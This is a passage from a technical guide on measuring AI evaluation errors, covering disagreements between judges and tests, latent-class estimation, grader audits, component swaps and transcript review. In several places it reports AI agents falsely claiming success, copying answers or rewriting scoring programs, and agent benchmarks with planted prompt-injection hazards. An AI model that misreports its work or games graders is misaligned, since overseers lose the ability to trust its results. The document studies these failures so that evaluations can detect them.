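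|---|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 513 | 6 | 99% |
| Only the judge passes | 27 | 54 | 33% |
| Only the tests pass | 57 | 34 | 63% |
| Both fail | 3 | 306 | 1% |

When the judge fails an output that the tests pass, the output is good with probability 57/91, or about 0.63. The judge is more likely to be wrong than the tests, but a team that always accepted the test result would be wrong in more than a third of these cases.

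The same result in odds shows where it comes from:

odds that the output is good = (0.60 / 0.40) × (0.10 / 0.85) × (0.95 / 0.10) ≈ 1.68

The first factor is the odds, before any grading, that the output is good. The second is the rate at which the judge fails good outputs divided by the rate at which it fails bad ones. The third is the rate at which good outputs pass the tests divided by the rate at which bad ones do. Odds of 1.68 to 1 correspond to a probability of 0.63 that the output is good.

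The third factor depends heavily on the tests. In the table below, the judge and the model stay the same and only the tests change.

| Tests | Sensitivity | Specificity | Good, if only the tests pass | Good, if only the judge passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.95 | 0.90 | 63% | 33% |
| Weak: they miss much bad work | 0.95 | 0.60 | 30% | 43% |
| Thorough | 0.95 | 0.98 | 89% | 31% |
| Over-strict: they also reject good work | 0.70 | 0.98 | 86% | 73% |

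When the tests are weak, the judge is usually right if it fails an output that they pass. An output that passes the judge but fails the tests is probably bad, unless the tests are too strict, in which case it is probably good. A team that tightens its tests to catch more bad work therefore needs to check that they still pass good work, or it will blame the judge for the tests' mistakes.

What a disagreement means also depends on how often the model is right. With the original tests, an output that passes the tests but fails the judge is good 91% of the time if the model gets 90% of tasks right, but only 22% of the time if it gets 20% right. The same disagreement can therefore be a sign of a harsh judge with the stronger model and of lenient tests with the weaker one.

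### Errors that coincide

These calculations assume that the two measures err independently given the output's quality. Under this assumption, the judge is equally likely to pass a bad output whether or not the tests passed it. In practice, some bad outputs are harder to recognise than others, and any measure is more likely to miss the harder ones.

In the example, the judge passes 15% of bad outputs and the tests pass 10%. If their errors are independent, both pass 1.5% of bad outputs, which is 6 in every 1,000 outputs overall. At the other extreme, the judge could pass every bad output that the tests pass. Both would then pass 10% of bad outputs, or 40 in every 1,000 outputs overall, although each measure's error rate would be unchanged.

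Overall agreement also rises, from 83% to 90%, although neither measure has improved. The remaining mistakes are now where nobody is looking for them, and a team that took agreement as a sign of accuracy would be wrongly reassured.

Rechecking only the cases on which two measures disagree, known in medical testing as *discrepant analysis*, makes this worse. Suppose a team has an expert settle every disagreement in the example and accepts the verdict wherever the two measures agree. The judge's true accuracy is 88%. The team would estimate it at 88.9% if the measures' errors were independent, which is close enough, but at 92.3% if the measures shared blind spots.

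Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, avoided this by rechecking every label. They had three Claude models review 90 patches to the web framework Django that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. The original labels, 60 wrong and 30 correct, came from strengthened tests. Shen and colleagues changed 11 of them. Eight patches moved from wrong to correct, seven because the test required a detail of the official fix, such as a helper function's name, and one because the test was broken. Three moved from correct to wrong because each doesn't handle an input that the official fix handles but no test sends.

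Even the corrected labels are uncertain. For 32 of the 55 patches now labelled wrong, the bug report may not require the behaviour that the failing test checks. The best AI reviewer still accepted 45% of the patches labelled wrong, but some of those acceptances may have been right.

### Estimating error rates when no measure is perfect

You can sometimes estimate the error rates of two imperfect measures without any human labels, but one set of outputs isn't enough. Cross-tabulating the two measures' pass/fail verdicts gives four shares that add up to 100%, so only three are independent. There are five unknowns: the share of good outputs, and each measure's sensitivity and specificity.

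In 1980, the statisticians Hui and Walter showed that a second group of cases can supply the missing equations. This works only if the share of good outputs differs between the groups and each measure has the same error rates in both. The second group then adds three numbers and only one unknown, which gives six equations for six unknowns. In an invented example, the model above is model A, and a second model, B, produces 30% good outputs.

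| | Both pass | Only the judge passes | Only the tests pass | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 51.9% | 8.1% | 9.1% | 30.9% |
| Model B | 26.7% | 10.8% | 8.8% | 53.7% |

A team would see only this table. The first step is to measure how much more often the two measures pass the same output than they would if their verdicts were unrelated. With independent errors, this excess is:

share that both pass − (judge's pass rate × tests' pass rate) = θ(1 − θ) × J(judge) × J(tests)

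As before, θ is the true share of good outputs and J is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. The excess is 0.519 − 0.600 × 0.610 = 0.153 for model A and 0.267 − 0.375 × 0.355 = 0.134 for model B.

The judge's pass rate is 0.225 higher for model A than for model B, and this gap equals (θ_A − θ_B) × J(judge). The tests' gap is 0.255 and equals (θ_A − θ_B) × J(tests). Dividing each model's excess by the product of the two gaps removes both J's:

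θ_A(1 − θ_A) / (θ_A − θ_B)² = 2.67

θ_B(1 − θ_B) / (θ_A − θ_B)² = 2.33

One solution gives the true values, 0.6 for model A and 0.3 for model B. The judge's J is then 0.225/0.3 = 0.75, and the sensitivities and specificities follow from the pass rates.

A second solution, 0.4 and 0.7, fits equally well but makes both J's negative. This would mean that both measures pass bad outputs more often than good ones, and the team has to rule it out on other grounds. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), which models repeated ratings by one judge, also requires J to be positive. On one benchmark, its smallest judge barely met this requirement, accepting about 88% of correct answers and 79% of wrong ones. Taking the majority verdict from many runs of that judge would not help, because it would accept most of the wrong answers.

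With three measures, a single group is enough, because the eight possible combinations of verdicts give seven independent numbers, enough to solve for the seven unknowns. *The cost of not having a perfect reference in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2016) writes out the equation for medical tests.

How well this works on real data depends on the assumptions. *Online Performance Estimation with Unlabeled Data* (2024) used the Hui–Walter method to estimate the error rates of two machine-learning classifiers, then checked the estimates against the true labels. Three of the four estimates were within about 0.03 of the true rates, and the fourth was off by 0.10 (0.310 against 0.211).

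Equal error rates in both groups are a strong assumption for automated judges. In Fiedler's biology comparison, the judge's J was far lower for one model's answers than for the other's. Grouping a single model's outputs by task difficulty might help, but a judge may well make more mistakes on the hard tasks.

The independence assumption does more damage because the data can't show when it fails. Suppose 6% of bad outputs pass both measures instead of 1.5%, and everything else in the example stays the same. The calculation would then put the judge's specificity at 0.90 instead of 0.85 and the tests' specificity at 0.96 instead of 0.90. It would also overstate the two shares of good outputs, at 63% and 35%. These wrong estimates would still fit the table perfectly, because the calculation fits six unknowns to six numbers. Some statistical models allow for dependent errors, and *Latent class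 multivariate probit and latent trait models for evaluating test accuracy* (2025) studies some of them in simulations. But their extra unknowns require more measures or further assumptions, and a few hundred expert labels may be easier to defend.

### When the objective measure is the faulty one

In *Back to Basics*, Pham-Dinh, Ishmam and colleagues (2026) grade every task in their benchmark twice and have people check both graders. The benchmark, MiniWeb, has 65 simulated websites and 369 tasks, such as using a map to find a café with a minimum rating. Each task requires one or more basic skills, such as filtering a list or dragging a slider.

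One grader is a set of *verifiers*, programs that check the server's request log for evidence of each required action. The other is an automated judge, Gemini 3.5 Flash, which reads a rubric, the same log and screenshots of what the agent saw. An attempt succeeds only if every required skill passes.

Both graders did well on controls. Pham-Dinh and colleagues tested them on 183 recordings of people completing the tasks, near misses made by cutting those recordings short before the last required step, and attempts in which nothing happened. The verifiers were right on 98.9% of these cases and the judge on 98.2%. Both rejected every empty attempt, and each accepted six of the 182 near misses.

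The verifiers scored perfectly on the complete recordings, but these controls could not have shown that a verifier was too strict, because Pham-Dinh and colleagues had left out 119 recordings that the current verifiers rejected. Many of those may deserve rejection, because a task changed after the recording or the recorder missed a form.

The two graders agreed on 93.1% of 3,689 attempts by ten AI agents (kappa = 0.85). The judge alone passed 201 attempts and the verifiers alone passed 52. If we assume the request log is correct, these disagreements suggest that the judge is too lenient.

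A human audit of 120 attempts on an earlier version of the benchmark suggests the opposite. A labeller used the screenshots and logs to decide whether each attempt had succeeded, without seeing either grader's verdict.

| Graders' verdicts | All attempts | Audited | What the labeller found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 1,235 | 30 | both right in 30 |
| Only the judge passes | 187 | 36 | judge right in 34 |
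| Only the verifiers pass | 81 | 24 | verifiers right in 19 |
| Both fail | 2,256 | 30 | both right in 27 |

(For the third row, the paper also credits the judge with seven of the 24. That can't be correct if the verifiers were right in 19, because only one of two opposite verdicts can be right. The verifiers have the majority either way.)

In both kinds of disagreement, the labeller usually sided with the grader that had passed the attempt, so most of these disagreements were good work that one grader had rejected. Scaling the labels up to all attempts suggests that the verifiers wrongly failed about 177 that the judge passed, and the judge wrongly failed about 64 that the verifiers passed. Overall, the judge agreed with the labeller on 92.2% of outcomes and the verifiers did on 88.9%, although the 95% intervals overlap.

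Both graders marked the attempts in the last row as failures, but 3 of the 30 sampled were successes. If the same share holds for all 2,256, about 226 were successes, nearly as many as in the two disagreement rows together. The sample is small, so the true number could be anywhere from about 50 to 600. If it is 226, the agents succeeded in about 45% of attempts, while the judge's score was 38% and the verifiers' was 35%, so both scores were too low. Comparing them with each other would not have revealed this.

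If the graders' errors on successful attempts were independent, only about nine of the 2,256 would be successes (177 × 64 / 1,235), and an audit of 30 would almost never find three. The graders probably tend to miss the same successes, and the most obvious possible cause is the request log, which both read. The labeller may also have made mistakes. A second labeller agreed with the first on 93.2% of the 111 attempts that neither marked as unsure.

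The audit found eight tasks with a wrong check or an unnecessary requirement. In one, which involved joining an online meeting, the verifier passed agents that had not entered the passcode. Pham-Dinh and colleagues fixed these tasks, corrected more verifiers in a final review and removed seven tasks. The audit measured the graders' accuracy before these repairs. Afterwards, the share of attempts that only the verifiers passed fell from 2.2% to 1.4%, but the share that only the judge passed rose slightly, from 5.0% to 5.4%. The verifiers may therefore still be rejecting a good deal of correct work.

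Neither measure was better on every kind of task. On dragging and gestures, the verifiers matched the labeller more often than the judge did (98.4% against 92.3%), though the audit had only 23 such cases. A log records a slider's exact final position, whereas the judge has to read it from a screenshot. The audit supports MiniWeb's use of the judge's verdicts for its published scores, but a team that cared mainly about dragging would have reason to choose the verifiers.

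### A judge that praised the bug

In MiniWeb, nothing pushed the agents to exploit the graders. Selecting outputs by their scores creates that pressure, because it favours whatever the measures fail to catch. Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, selected outputs this way but kept a second test suite out of the selection.

Claude Sonnet 5 wrote eight candidate programs at a time for a small Python task. Half of each candidate's score came from *visible tests* and half from an automated judge, Claude Opus 4.8. The two highest-scoring candidates seeded the next batch, for 12 rounds and 96 candidates in all. Separate *held-out tests*, which did not affect selection, measured whether each program was correct.

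Before relying on the held-out tests, Gozel checked whether they failed good code or passed bad code. For the second check, she wrote 16 broken programs, and the tests failed 15 of them. The one they passed sorts the caller's list as a side effect. They missed it because the only test for that side effect used a list that was already sorted.

To check whether the tests required more than the task description did, she traced each test to a sentence in the description. Two tests had no matching sentence, and she found them only after the experiment had run. When she rescored every stored program without those two tests, the number of programs counted as wrongly approved did not change, but the average held-out score on one task fell from about 0.68 to 0.52 because every program had passed one of the removed tests.

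Gozel also asks whether each held-out test adds anything to the visible ones. She calls a test *reachable* if some known faulty program passes all the visible tests but fails that one. Twelve of the 13 were reachable. This count is more useful than the total number of held-out tests, because tests that repeat the visible ones don't provide a second measure.

One task was to merge overlapping or touching intervals. The intervals (1, 2) and (2, 3) touch and should become (1, 3), while (1, 2) and (3, 4) don't touch and should stay separate. The winning program merged (1, 2) and (3, 4) too. It passed every visible test because none included an input where this error changed the output. The judge gave the program full marks and quoted the faulty condition as a reason for the score.

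In the first run, 90 of the 96 candidates scored at least 0.8 but failed the held-out tests, and in the second run 93 did. These runs filled the top left cell of the table at the start of this section almost entirely with faulty programs. The judge and the visible tests were different kinds of measure, but both missed the same mistake.

Gozel then tried a known defence, in which the judge first solves the task and accepts only candidates that match its own answer. On the interval task, the number of wrongly approved candidates fell to zero in both runs. On another task, parsing durations written as text, it rose from 37 to 50 in one run and from 41 to 75 in the other. The judge's own solution accepted malformed text, so the judge approved programs with the same fault.

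A judge's own answer can therefore serve as a second measure only if the judge can do the task. Gozel tested this by having each judge attempt each task three times and running the held-out tests on the solutions. Opus 4.8 solved the interval task once. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 solved it all three times, and as a judge of the same task it wrongly approved only four of 96 candidates. Neither model solved the duration task.

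The study covers four small tasks, and two showed no effect because the generator wrote correct programs from the start. Gozel is also founding a company that assesses automated evaluators. She has published the test suites, the broken programs and a record of every candidate, so others can check the held-out results.

### Measures of different qualities

Two measures sometimes disagree because each correctly measures something different. In METR's study of SWE-bench, maintainers reviewed 296 patches by AI agents without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. As a baseline, they also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted, and would have merged only 68% of them.

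METR therefore divides every merge rate by 0.68, so an agent scores 50% if the maintainers would merge 34% of its patches. On this scale, the agents scored an average of 24 points lower than under the benchmark's tests, compared with 35 points lower without the adjustment. In terms of the Rogan–Gladen correction, dividing by 0.68 assumes that the maintainers have a sensitivity of 0.68 and a specificity of 1, meaning that they sometimes reject acceptable work but never accept bad work. This probably overstates slightly how reliably they reject bad work.

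The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some patches did not fix the bug or broke other code, which the tests were too weak to catch. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, and in those cases both measures may be right. METR also had maintainers review 31 patches that had failed the tests, and found that the tests had rejected valid work on only one of 27 bug reports. With so few cases, the true share could be as high as 19%.

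*SWE-Gate* (2026) turns maintainers' review comments into separate tests. It reports separately whether a patch fixes the problem and whether it meets the reviewers' other requirements, such as compatibility. Many patches passed the tests for the fix but failed the tests for the other requirements. With separate results, a team can see that a patch works but isn't ready to merge, and doesn't have to wonder which grader is broken.

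Even a measure of the right quality can be hard to trust. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) studies patches that coding agents claim make software faster. Running time is a natural second measure of that claim, but even an accurate timing can mislead if the wrong workload is run. In a pilot, the study re-ran some of the patches that projects had rejected. The claimed benefit appeared in a quarter of them and failed to appear in more than half. Most of the failures, though, came from workloads that the checking agent had made up, and a patch that speeds up one kind of workload may do nothing for another.

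### The neutrinos that seemed to arrive early

In physics, a second measure once exposed a fault that years of careful calibration had missed. In September 2011, researchers at OPERA, a detector under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy, announced that neutrinos sent from CERN, 730 km away, had travelled faster than light. Astronomy's *OPERA experiment reports anomaly in flight time of neutrinos* (2011) gives the excess speed as 20 parts per million. The physicist Matt Strassler says the neutrinos arrived 60 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) too early.

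The team had checked its timing thoroughly. The revised version of *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* (2011) describes how Swiss and German metrology institutes calibrated the clocks that linked the two sites. The team had also used two methods to measure the delay in the 8.3 km optical fibre that carried the time signal underground, and the results agreed. But it made those measurements in 2006 and 2007, before the fault existed.

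In October and November 2011, OPERA repeated the experiment with very short pulses of neutrinos to test whether the shape of the original, longer pulses had distorted the result. The measured arrival times still depended on the same fibre and clock, so the repeat could not expose a fault in either.

In December 2011, the team measured the fibre's delay again and found that it was 73.2 nanoseconds longer than before. The cause was a poorly connected optical cable, which let through less light and so slowed the electronics that turned the light into a time signal. The team also found that an oscillator in the detector's clock ran slightly fast. Physics Today's *CERN issues statement about OPERA neutrino result* (2012) reported that the two faults worked in opposite directions, so the oscillator had partly hidden the effect of the loose cable.

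The re-measurement alone could not show how long the cable had been loose, and a cable that came loose in November 2011 could not have explained three years of data. The answer came from muons, charged particles that cosmic rays produce in the atmosphere. A few pass through the mountain almost horizontally, crossing OPERA and then LVD, another detector about 160 metres further on. The flight time between the two should never change. *Time-Shift in the OPERA set-up* (2012) reports 306 such muons over about 1,200 days of recording.

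The time difference jumped by 73.2 ± 9 nanoseconds around August 2008, stayed constant until December 2011, and returned to its old value when the team reconnected the cable. The shift lasted through the whole period of the neutrino data.

The muon measurement was much less precise than OPERA's own calibration, and the researchers had collected the data for a different purpose. It was valuable because it depended on very little that the neutrino result depended on. It needed no beam from CERN, no satellite link between the sites and no exact figure for the 730 km between them. It could not have shown on its own which detector's clock had shifted, but the fibre measurement did.

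After correcting for the faults, OPERA found that the neutrinos arrived 6.5 nanoseconds earlier than light would have, with a statistical uncertainty of 7.4 nanoseconds and a systematic uncertainty of about 8, so there was no evidence that they travelled faster than light. In June 2012, CERN's update to *OPERA experiment reports anomaly in flight time of neutrinos* (2011) announced that four experiments at Gran Sasso, including OPERA and LVD, measured flight times consistent with the speed of light.

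### Choosing a second measure

It helps to choose the second measure based on the fault the team suspects. If the team thinks the judge rewards long answers, almost any fixed rule that ignores length will do. If it suspects that the task description is ambiguous, tests based on that description will have the same ambiguity, so review by a person who knows what the task was for would be a better choice.

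The team can then list what the two measures share, including input files, reference answers, the people who wrote them and any model involved. A second language model may have learned the same misconceptions from similar training data, so it is a weaker check on a judge than it appears. In MiniWeb, the judge and the verifiers had different designs but read the same log. A verifier that checked the final state of the website's database would at least have used a different source.

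The second measure also needs its own positive and negative controls, chosen without using the measure itself. If the team drops every known good output that the measure rejects, the remaining ones can't show that it is too strict. The measure must also be precise enough to detect a fault of the suspected size. The muon measurement's 9-nanosecond uncertainty was small beside a 73-nanosecond shift, but it would have been too large to detect a 5-nanosecond shift.

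If the team selects models, prompts or outputs by score, it should not use the second measure in the selection. Otherwise, the remaining outputs will tend to satisfy both measures, whether or not they are good.

A team can apply an expensive measure, such as expert review, to a sample from all four cells. Disagreements warrant a higher sampling rate because they contain more errors per output, but some agreements need checking too. In the invented example, if the team reads 60 of the outputs that both measures pass and finds none bad, it can be fairly confident that fewer than 5% of such outputs are bad. With the fully shared blind spot described earlier, about 7% would be bad, and a sample of 60 would miss them all only about 1% of the time.

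## Locating a fault by swapping components and reading transcripts

A team can use a second measure to catch a wrong verdict on a particular output, but not to find which of several recent changes moved the average score. For that, the team can change one component, keep everything else fixed, and see whether the score moves.

The team whose pass rate fell from 70% to 50% had changed both its model and its judge, so it has each judge score both sets of 400 outputs. This is a *crossed design*, here with invented pass rates:

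| | Old judge | New judge | Effect of the new judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model's outputs | 70% | 52% | −18 points |
| New model's outputs | 68% | 50% | −18 points |
| Effect of the new outputs | −2 points | −2 points | |

The new judge lowers the pass rate by 18 points on either model's outputs, and the new model's outputs lower it by 2 points under either judge. Together these account for the whole 20-point fall, so going back to the old model would recover only 2 of those points.

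The 18-point difference between the judges is well beyond chance because both scored the same outputs. If 80 of the old outputs went from pass to fail and 8 went the other way, the standard error would be about 2 points. The 2-point difference is between two different sets of outputs, and its standard error is about 3.3 points if we treat the sets as independent. The new model may therefore be slightly worse, equally good or slightly better.

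None of this shows whether the new judge is too strict or the old one was too lenient. An expert could settle the question by labelling a sample of the 88 old outputs on which the judges disagree.

The team can then look for the cause inside the judge. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026) defines a judge as a combination of model checkpoint, chat template, rubric, decoding settings, parser and serving software, and treats a change to any of them as a new judge. The parser is the easiest part to test, since the team can run a corrected one on the judge's stored replies.

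Zhang and Yang narrowed down a fault in this way when the newer Mistral judge gave 93% of research proposals the same score. The parser read all 252 replies they checked, and the judge's written reasons were specific to each proposal. When they asked the judge only to list defects, it found more in the flawed proposals than in the clean ones, so it could still tell them apart even though its scores no longer showed the difference.

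### When the split is not unique

The two effects in the table add up neatly because neither depends on the other. The result would look different if the new judge mishandled the new model's style:

| | Old judge | New judge |
|---|---|---|
| Old model's outputs | 70% | 66% |
| New model's outputs | 68% | 50% |

The total fall is still 20 points, but the split depends on which component we change first, and neither order is more correct. If we change the judge first, we attribute 4 points to the judge and 16 to the outputs. If we change the outputs first, we attribute 18 points to the judge and 2 to the outputs.

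The difference comes from an *interaction*, meaning that the effect of one change depends on the other:

interaction = 50 − 66 − 68 + 70 = −14 points

Averaging over the two orders attributes 11 points of the drop to the judge and 9 to the outputs. These shares are *Shapley values*, from a game theory rule for dividing a joint result. They always add up to the right total, but here they hide the fact that most of the drop occurs only when the two changes are combined. Changing the judge alone lowers the score by 4 points, changing the outputs alone lowers it by 2, and combining the changes lowers it by another 14. The team should read the new outputs that the old judge passed and the new judge failed.

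Real judges do show interactions. When Zhang and Yang reworded the prompt without changing its meaning, the newer Mistral judge's scores spread out again, though not to the older version's level, while the older judge was unaffected. The newer Gemma judge was stricter than the older one on some levels of proposal quality and more lenient on others. Such differences can cancel out in an average, so a team should count how many verdicts changed in each direction as well as comparing pass rates.

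A crossed design also needs the old judge to be available and unchanged. Some providers use model names as aliases, which they can later point to a different model. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay marking, therefore had every judge rescore a fixed set of 12 essays at intervals. One provider withdrew its judge partway through, and all 12 requests failed. Our team should likewise have the old judge rescore the old outputs and check that it still passes about 70%, because the stored figure could come from a judge that no longer exists.

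If the old judge is no longer available, the team can use items that people have already labelled. Li runs one alarm on the product's scores and another on the judge's scores for the labelled items. If the judge alarm sounds before the product alarm or within a set period after it, Li attributes the fault to the judge, because a changed judge would also have distorted the product's scores. In tests with a stricter scoring prompt, this rule correctly identified the judge as the cause in 110 of 120 runs. But the rule can't identify both as causes, so the team would miss a model that got worse in the same week. The crossed design would have detected both changes.

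### Swapping the harness, resources or prompt

A judge can rescore stored outputs, but a new harness, memory limit or prompt requires new runs of the model. Results vary by chance between runs, so a single run per cell of the table is rarely enough. It also helps to alternate between configurations instead of finishing one before starting the next, because otherwise a temporary problem at the provider could look like the effect of a new prompt.

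Testing every combination soon takes too many runs. Five components, each with an old and a new version, have 32 combinations. A smaller plan tests 12: the old pipeline, the old pipeline with each component updated in turn, the new pipeline, and the new pipeline with each component restored in turn. If updating the harness lowers the score by 3 points in the old pipeline but restoring it raises the score by 12 in the new one, the harness is interacting with something else that changed. The team can then test swapping the harness together with other components.

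Some combinations won't run. For example, a new model may need a tool-call format that the old harness doesn't support. The runs in that cell are invalid, and scoring the cell as zero would create a large false interaction.

A swap must also change only the intended component. For example, if a longer prompt uses up part of the token limit, the team has also changed the resources available to the model.

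### Variants of one scenario

The same method can trace a failure within a single task. Lia and Roy Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, start with tasks in which an agent uses a simulated person's apps, and then plant up to four hazards:

- **Authority:** someone other than the user asks for a change to the task.
- **Injection:** a record that the agent reads contains an instruction to do something unrelated.
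- **Boundary:** a text asks for a change in an app that the task doesn't involve.
- **Fault:** an app returns an error that leaves it unclear whether the agent's change went through.

All variants of a task have the same instruction and the same correct result. The *twin* has no hazard, each *ablation* has one, and the *compound* has all of them. For a failure *k* in the compound, such as an irreversible change outside the task, Lia and Roy Dipta find the hazards that also produce it alone:

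A(k) = the set of hazards whose ablation also shows failure k

If the set contains one hazard, they attribute the failure to it. If the set is empty, they record an interaction. If it contains several hazards, they do not attribute the failure to any of them.

| Variant | Average pass rate, 16 models | Loss from the twin |
|---|---|---|
| Twin | 69.5% | |
| Authority only | 37.7% | 31.8 points |
| Boundary only | 53.6% | 15.9 points |
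| Fault only | 56.6% | 12.9 points |
| Injection only | 62.8% | 6.7 points |
| Compound | 31.3% | 38.2 points |

The four separate losses add up to 67.3 points, far more than the 38.2 points lost in the compound. A task can fail only once, so two hazards that would each break the same task remove only one pass when combined. The gap therefore does not mean that the hazards weaken one another.

The rule attributes 60.0% of individual failures in the compound to a single hazard. Another 21.1% appear in several ablations and 18.9% in none. Lia and Roy Dipta treat the 18.9% as an upper bound on interactions. Chance alone could produce some of these cases. If a hazard causes a certain failure in half of all runs, its ablation will miss about half of the failures it causes in the compound.

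The rule also does not use the twin. Agents wrongly claimed success or described actions they had not taken in 27.4% of twin runs, which contained no hazard. If such a claim appears in the compound and in one ablation, the rule attributes it to that hazard, although the agent might have made the claim without the hazard. A team using the method should run each variant several times and compare how often a failure occurs with and without the hazard.

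The team could plant suspected measurement faults in the same way, for example by removing a package or lowering the memory limit.

### What a transcript can show

Swapping components identifies which one matters, but it doesn't explain what went wrong. For that, someone has to read the *transcript*, which records the instructions given to the model, its messages and tool calls, and the tools' outputs. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, list signals to look for, many of which appear in the middle column below. A reader should also look for evidence against the first explanation that comes to mind.

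| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The run crashed | The record breaks off after a timeout or memory error, with no final answer | The model's own program never finished or filled the memory |
| A tool was missing | "Command not found" or "module not found", even when the agent tries a correct command | The agent misspelled the command or ignored an equivalent tool |
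| The task was impossible | Several models reach the same sensible answer and all fail, or the instruction contradicts the reference answer | One run passes without a shortcut |
| The model refused | It declines, or drifts to something else without attempting the task | It objects at first, then makes a serious attempt |
| The model made a real error | The tools and instructions are sound, and a specific step is wrong | An earlier tool result was cut short or incorrect |

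Searching transcripts for keywords finds only the obvious refusals. Dubois and colleagues investigated unexpectedly low scores on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges. Searching for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" found some refusals but missed others, because models refuse in many ways, so they had a language model sort the transcripts into four levels of refusal. In early trials, this model sometimes continued the hacking task instead of classifying the transcript. A model used this way is an automated judge and needs the same calibration as any other.

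To estimate how common a fault is, the team needs a random sample of both passes and fails. It can add a targeted sample of the most suspicious runs, such as runs that passed in very few steps, runs that stopped near a limit, and runs by agents that solved hard tasks but failed easy ones. These extra runs should not count towards the estimate.

Reading transcripts of successful runs can reveal shortcuts and help check whether a supposed cause of failure is real. A "command not found" error in 60% of failed transcripts is weak evidence that the missing command caused the failures if 55% of successful transcripts also contain it, since most agents evidently get around the problem. Kirgis and colleagues recommend making this comparison first and avoiding causal claims without an experiment. A simple experiment here would be to install the command and rerun the tasks.

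Kirgis and colleagues read transcripts from the airline part of τ-bench and found flaws in 25 of the 50 tasks. Nine had reference answers that conflicted with the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. To find these flaws, the researchers looked for tasks that agents almost never passed and tasks that stronger agents failed more often than weaker ones. Two language models then assessed whether each answer deserved a pass, without seeing the grader's verdict, and a person checked every task the models flagged.

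They measured the share of tasks that an agent passes on all five attempts. Averaged over 13 models, this share rose from 20.8% to 40.0% when they removed the flawed tasks, which implies that agents scored only about 1.6% on the 25 excluded tasks. Removing broken tasks would raise the average this way, but so would removing the 25 hardest sound tasks, so the evidence that these tasks are flawed comes from the check of each task, not from the higher score. The search also started from tasks that agents failed, so it was unlikely to find tasks that are too easy to pass. Zhu and colleagues had already used an empty agent to show that this benchmark has those as well.

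### Checking the reviewers

A reviewer who knows that a run failed will look for a mistake and usually find one. The blinding used for calibration labels therefore applies here too. Dubois and colleagues also advise hiding the researchers' expected result from reviewers and showing them the transcripts in random order. Reviewers eventually need to see the grader's verdict to tell whether it was wrong, but they can record what happened in the run before they look at it.

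Some transcripts also need two reviewers, whose overall agreement rate can hide serious disagreement about rare categories. In an invented example, two reviewers read 100 failures and each labels five as crashes, but they agree on only two. They agree on 94 of the 100 transcripts, but Cohen's kappa is only 0.37 because they disagree about six of the eight that either called a crash. The team should rewrite its definition of a crash before it reports a crash rate.

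### METR's "spurious" failures

Once reviewers know why a run failed, they have to decide whether the failure counts against the model. In guidelines for measuring dangerous capabilities, METR (2024) sorts failures by how easily someone could fix them.

A *spurious* failure is unrelated to the model's underlying ability, and a small fix removes it on nearly all tasks. Bugs, such as the agent's software cutting off part of the instructions, always count as spurious. METR also counts refusals, as well as answers that the agent submits without checking when it has plenty of its token budget left. A *real* failure has no obvious fix, as when a model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept. In a *tradeoff*, a fix that helps on one task may hurt performance on others. For example, an agent may check every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens, but telling it to check less could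 cause mistakes on other tasks.

METR's category of spurious failures is broader than measurement failure, since it includes refusals, which are genuine model behaviour. METR sets refusals aside because a small amount of further training could remove them, and its guidelines aim to measure what someone could get the model to do. In an evaluation of how the model treats ordinary users, a refusal is a valid result.

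Under METR's guidelines, evaluators can fix the cause of a spurious failure and rerun the task, repair the run and let it continue from that point, or count the failure as a success. The last option is the most generous, since the model might have failed even with the problem fixed. METR also asks for a written explanation of every failure so that an outsider can check the classification.

These decisions leave room for bias, and METR says that evaluators must not use them to lower the total score. If rerunning or excluding tasks makes a model look much less capable, METR treats this as evidence that someone is gaming the evaluation, because a low score benefits the developer. A benchmark on which developers want high scores needs a safeguard against raising the score instead. METR describes its guidelines as informed guesses and has not confirmed by experiment that its three categories are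 distinct.

### Testing an explanation on new tasks

An explanation drawn from one transcript may fit only that transcript. *ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tests such explanations with *sibling tasks*, which keep the suspected cause but change the subject, data or output format. If an agent computes a total but never saves the required report, a sibling might ask it to query a database and save the answer in another format. A language model then judges whether the agent makes the same error.

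An error counts as agent behaviour if it recurs in at least two-thirds of the siblings, with a minimum of three. Huang and colleagues tested 119 explanations:

| Result | Explanations |
|---|---|
| Recurred in no sibling | 48 (40.3%) |
| Recurred in some, but fewer than two-thirds | 26 (21.8%) |
| Recurred in at least two-thirds | 20 (16.8%) |
| Fewer than three siblings tested | 25 (21.0%) |

Only about a fifth of the 94 explanations that had enough siblings met the criterion, so a convincing account of one failure is weak evidence of a general habit. An error that doesn't recur may still be real. With three attempts at each of three siblings, an error the agent makes in one run out of ten would not appear in any of them about 39% of the time.

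Recurrence doesn't show that the model is at fault either. The siblings use the same harness, so a harness that drops the final message would cause the same failure in all of them. To rule this out, the team has to run the siblings with another harness.

Huang and colleagues also checked the tasks themselves. Over 1,451 rounds of building tasks, 349 candidates failed the usual controls (a reference solution and an empty attempt). A reviewing model then rejected 638 that had passed, most often because the grader would reward a shortcut. Of 940 failures on the remaining tasks, 95.0% were substantive, 3.1% came from the harness and 1.9% from formatting. Unscreened benchmarks may well have a larger share of harness and formatting faults.

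### Cheating is both behaviour and a measurement failure

When an agent copies the answer or rewrites the scoring program, the run contains both genuine behaviour and a measurement failure, and a team that records only one of them loses information.

*Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides the problem into three steps: the evaluation exposes a shortcut, the agent uses it, and the score then overstates the agent's skill. An exposed answer file doesn't affect the score if the agent never uses it. An agent can also inflate its score without breaking any rule, for example by finding the published solution in an ordinary web search. And if a grader passes an empty answer, the score is misleading even though nobody cheated.

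Shao and colleagues measure the shortcut's effect by taking the score with the shortcut and subtracting the score on the same task without it. This is another component swap, and a 2026 audit by Cursor shows why it is needed alongside the transcripts. Cursor sells an AI code editor and its own coding model, Composer, which competes with the main model in the audit.

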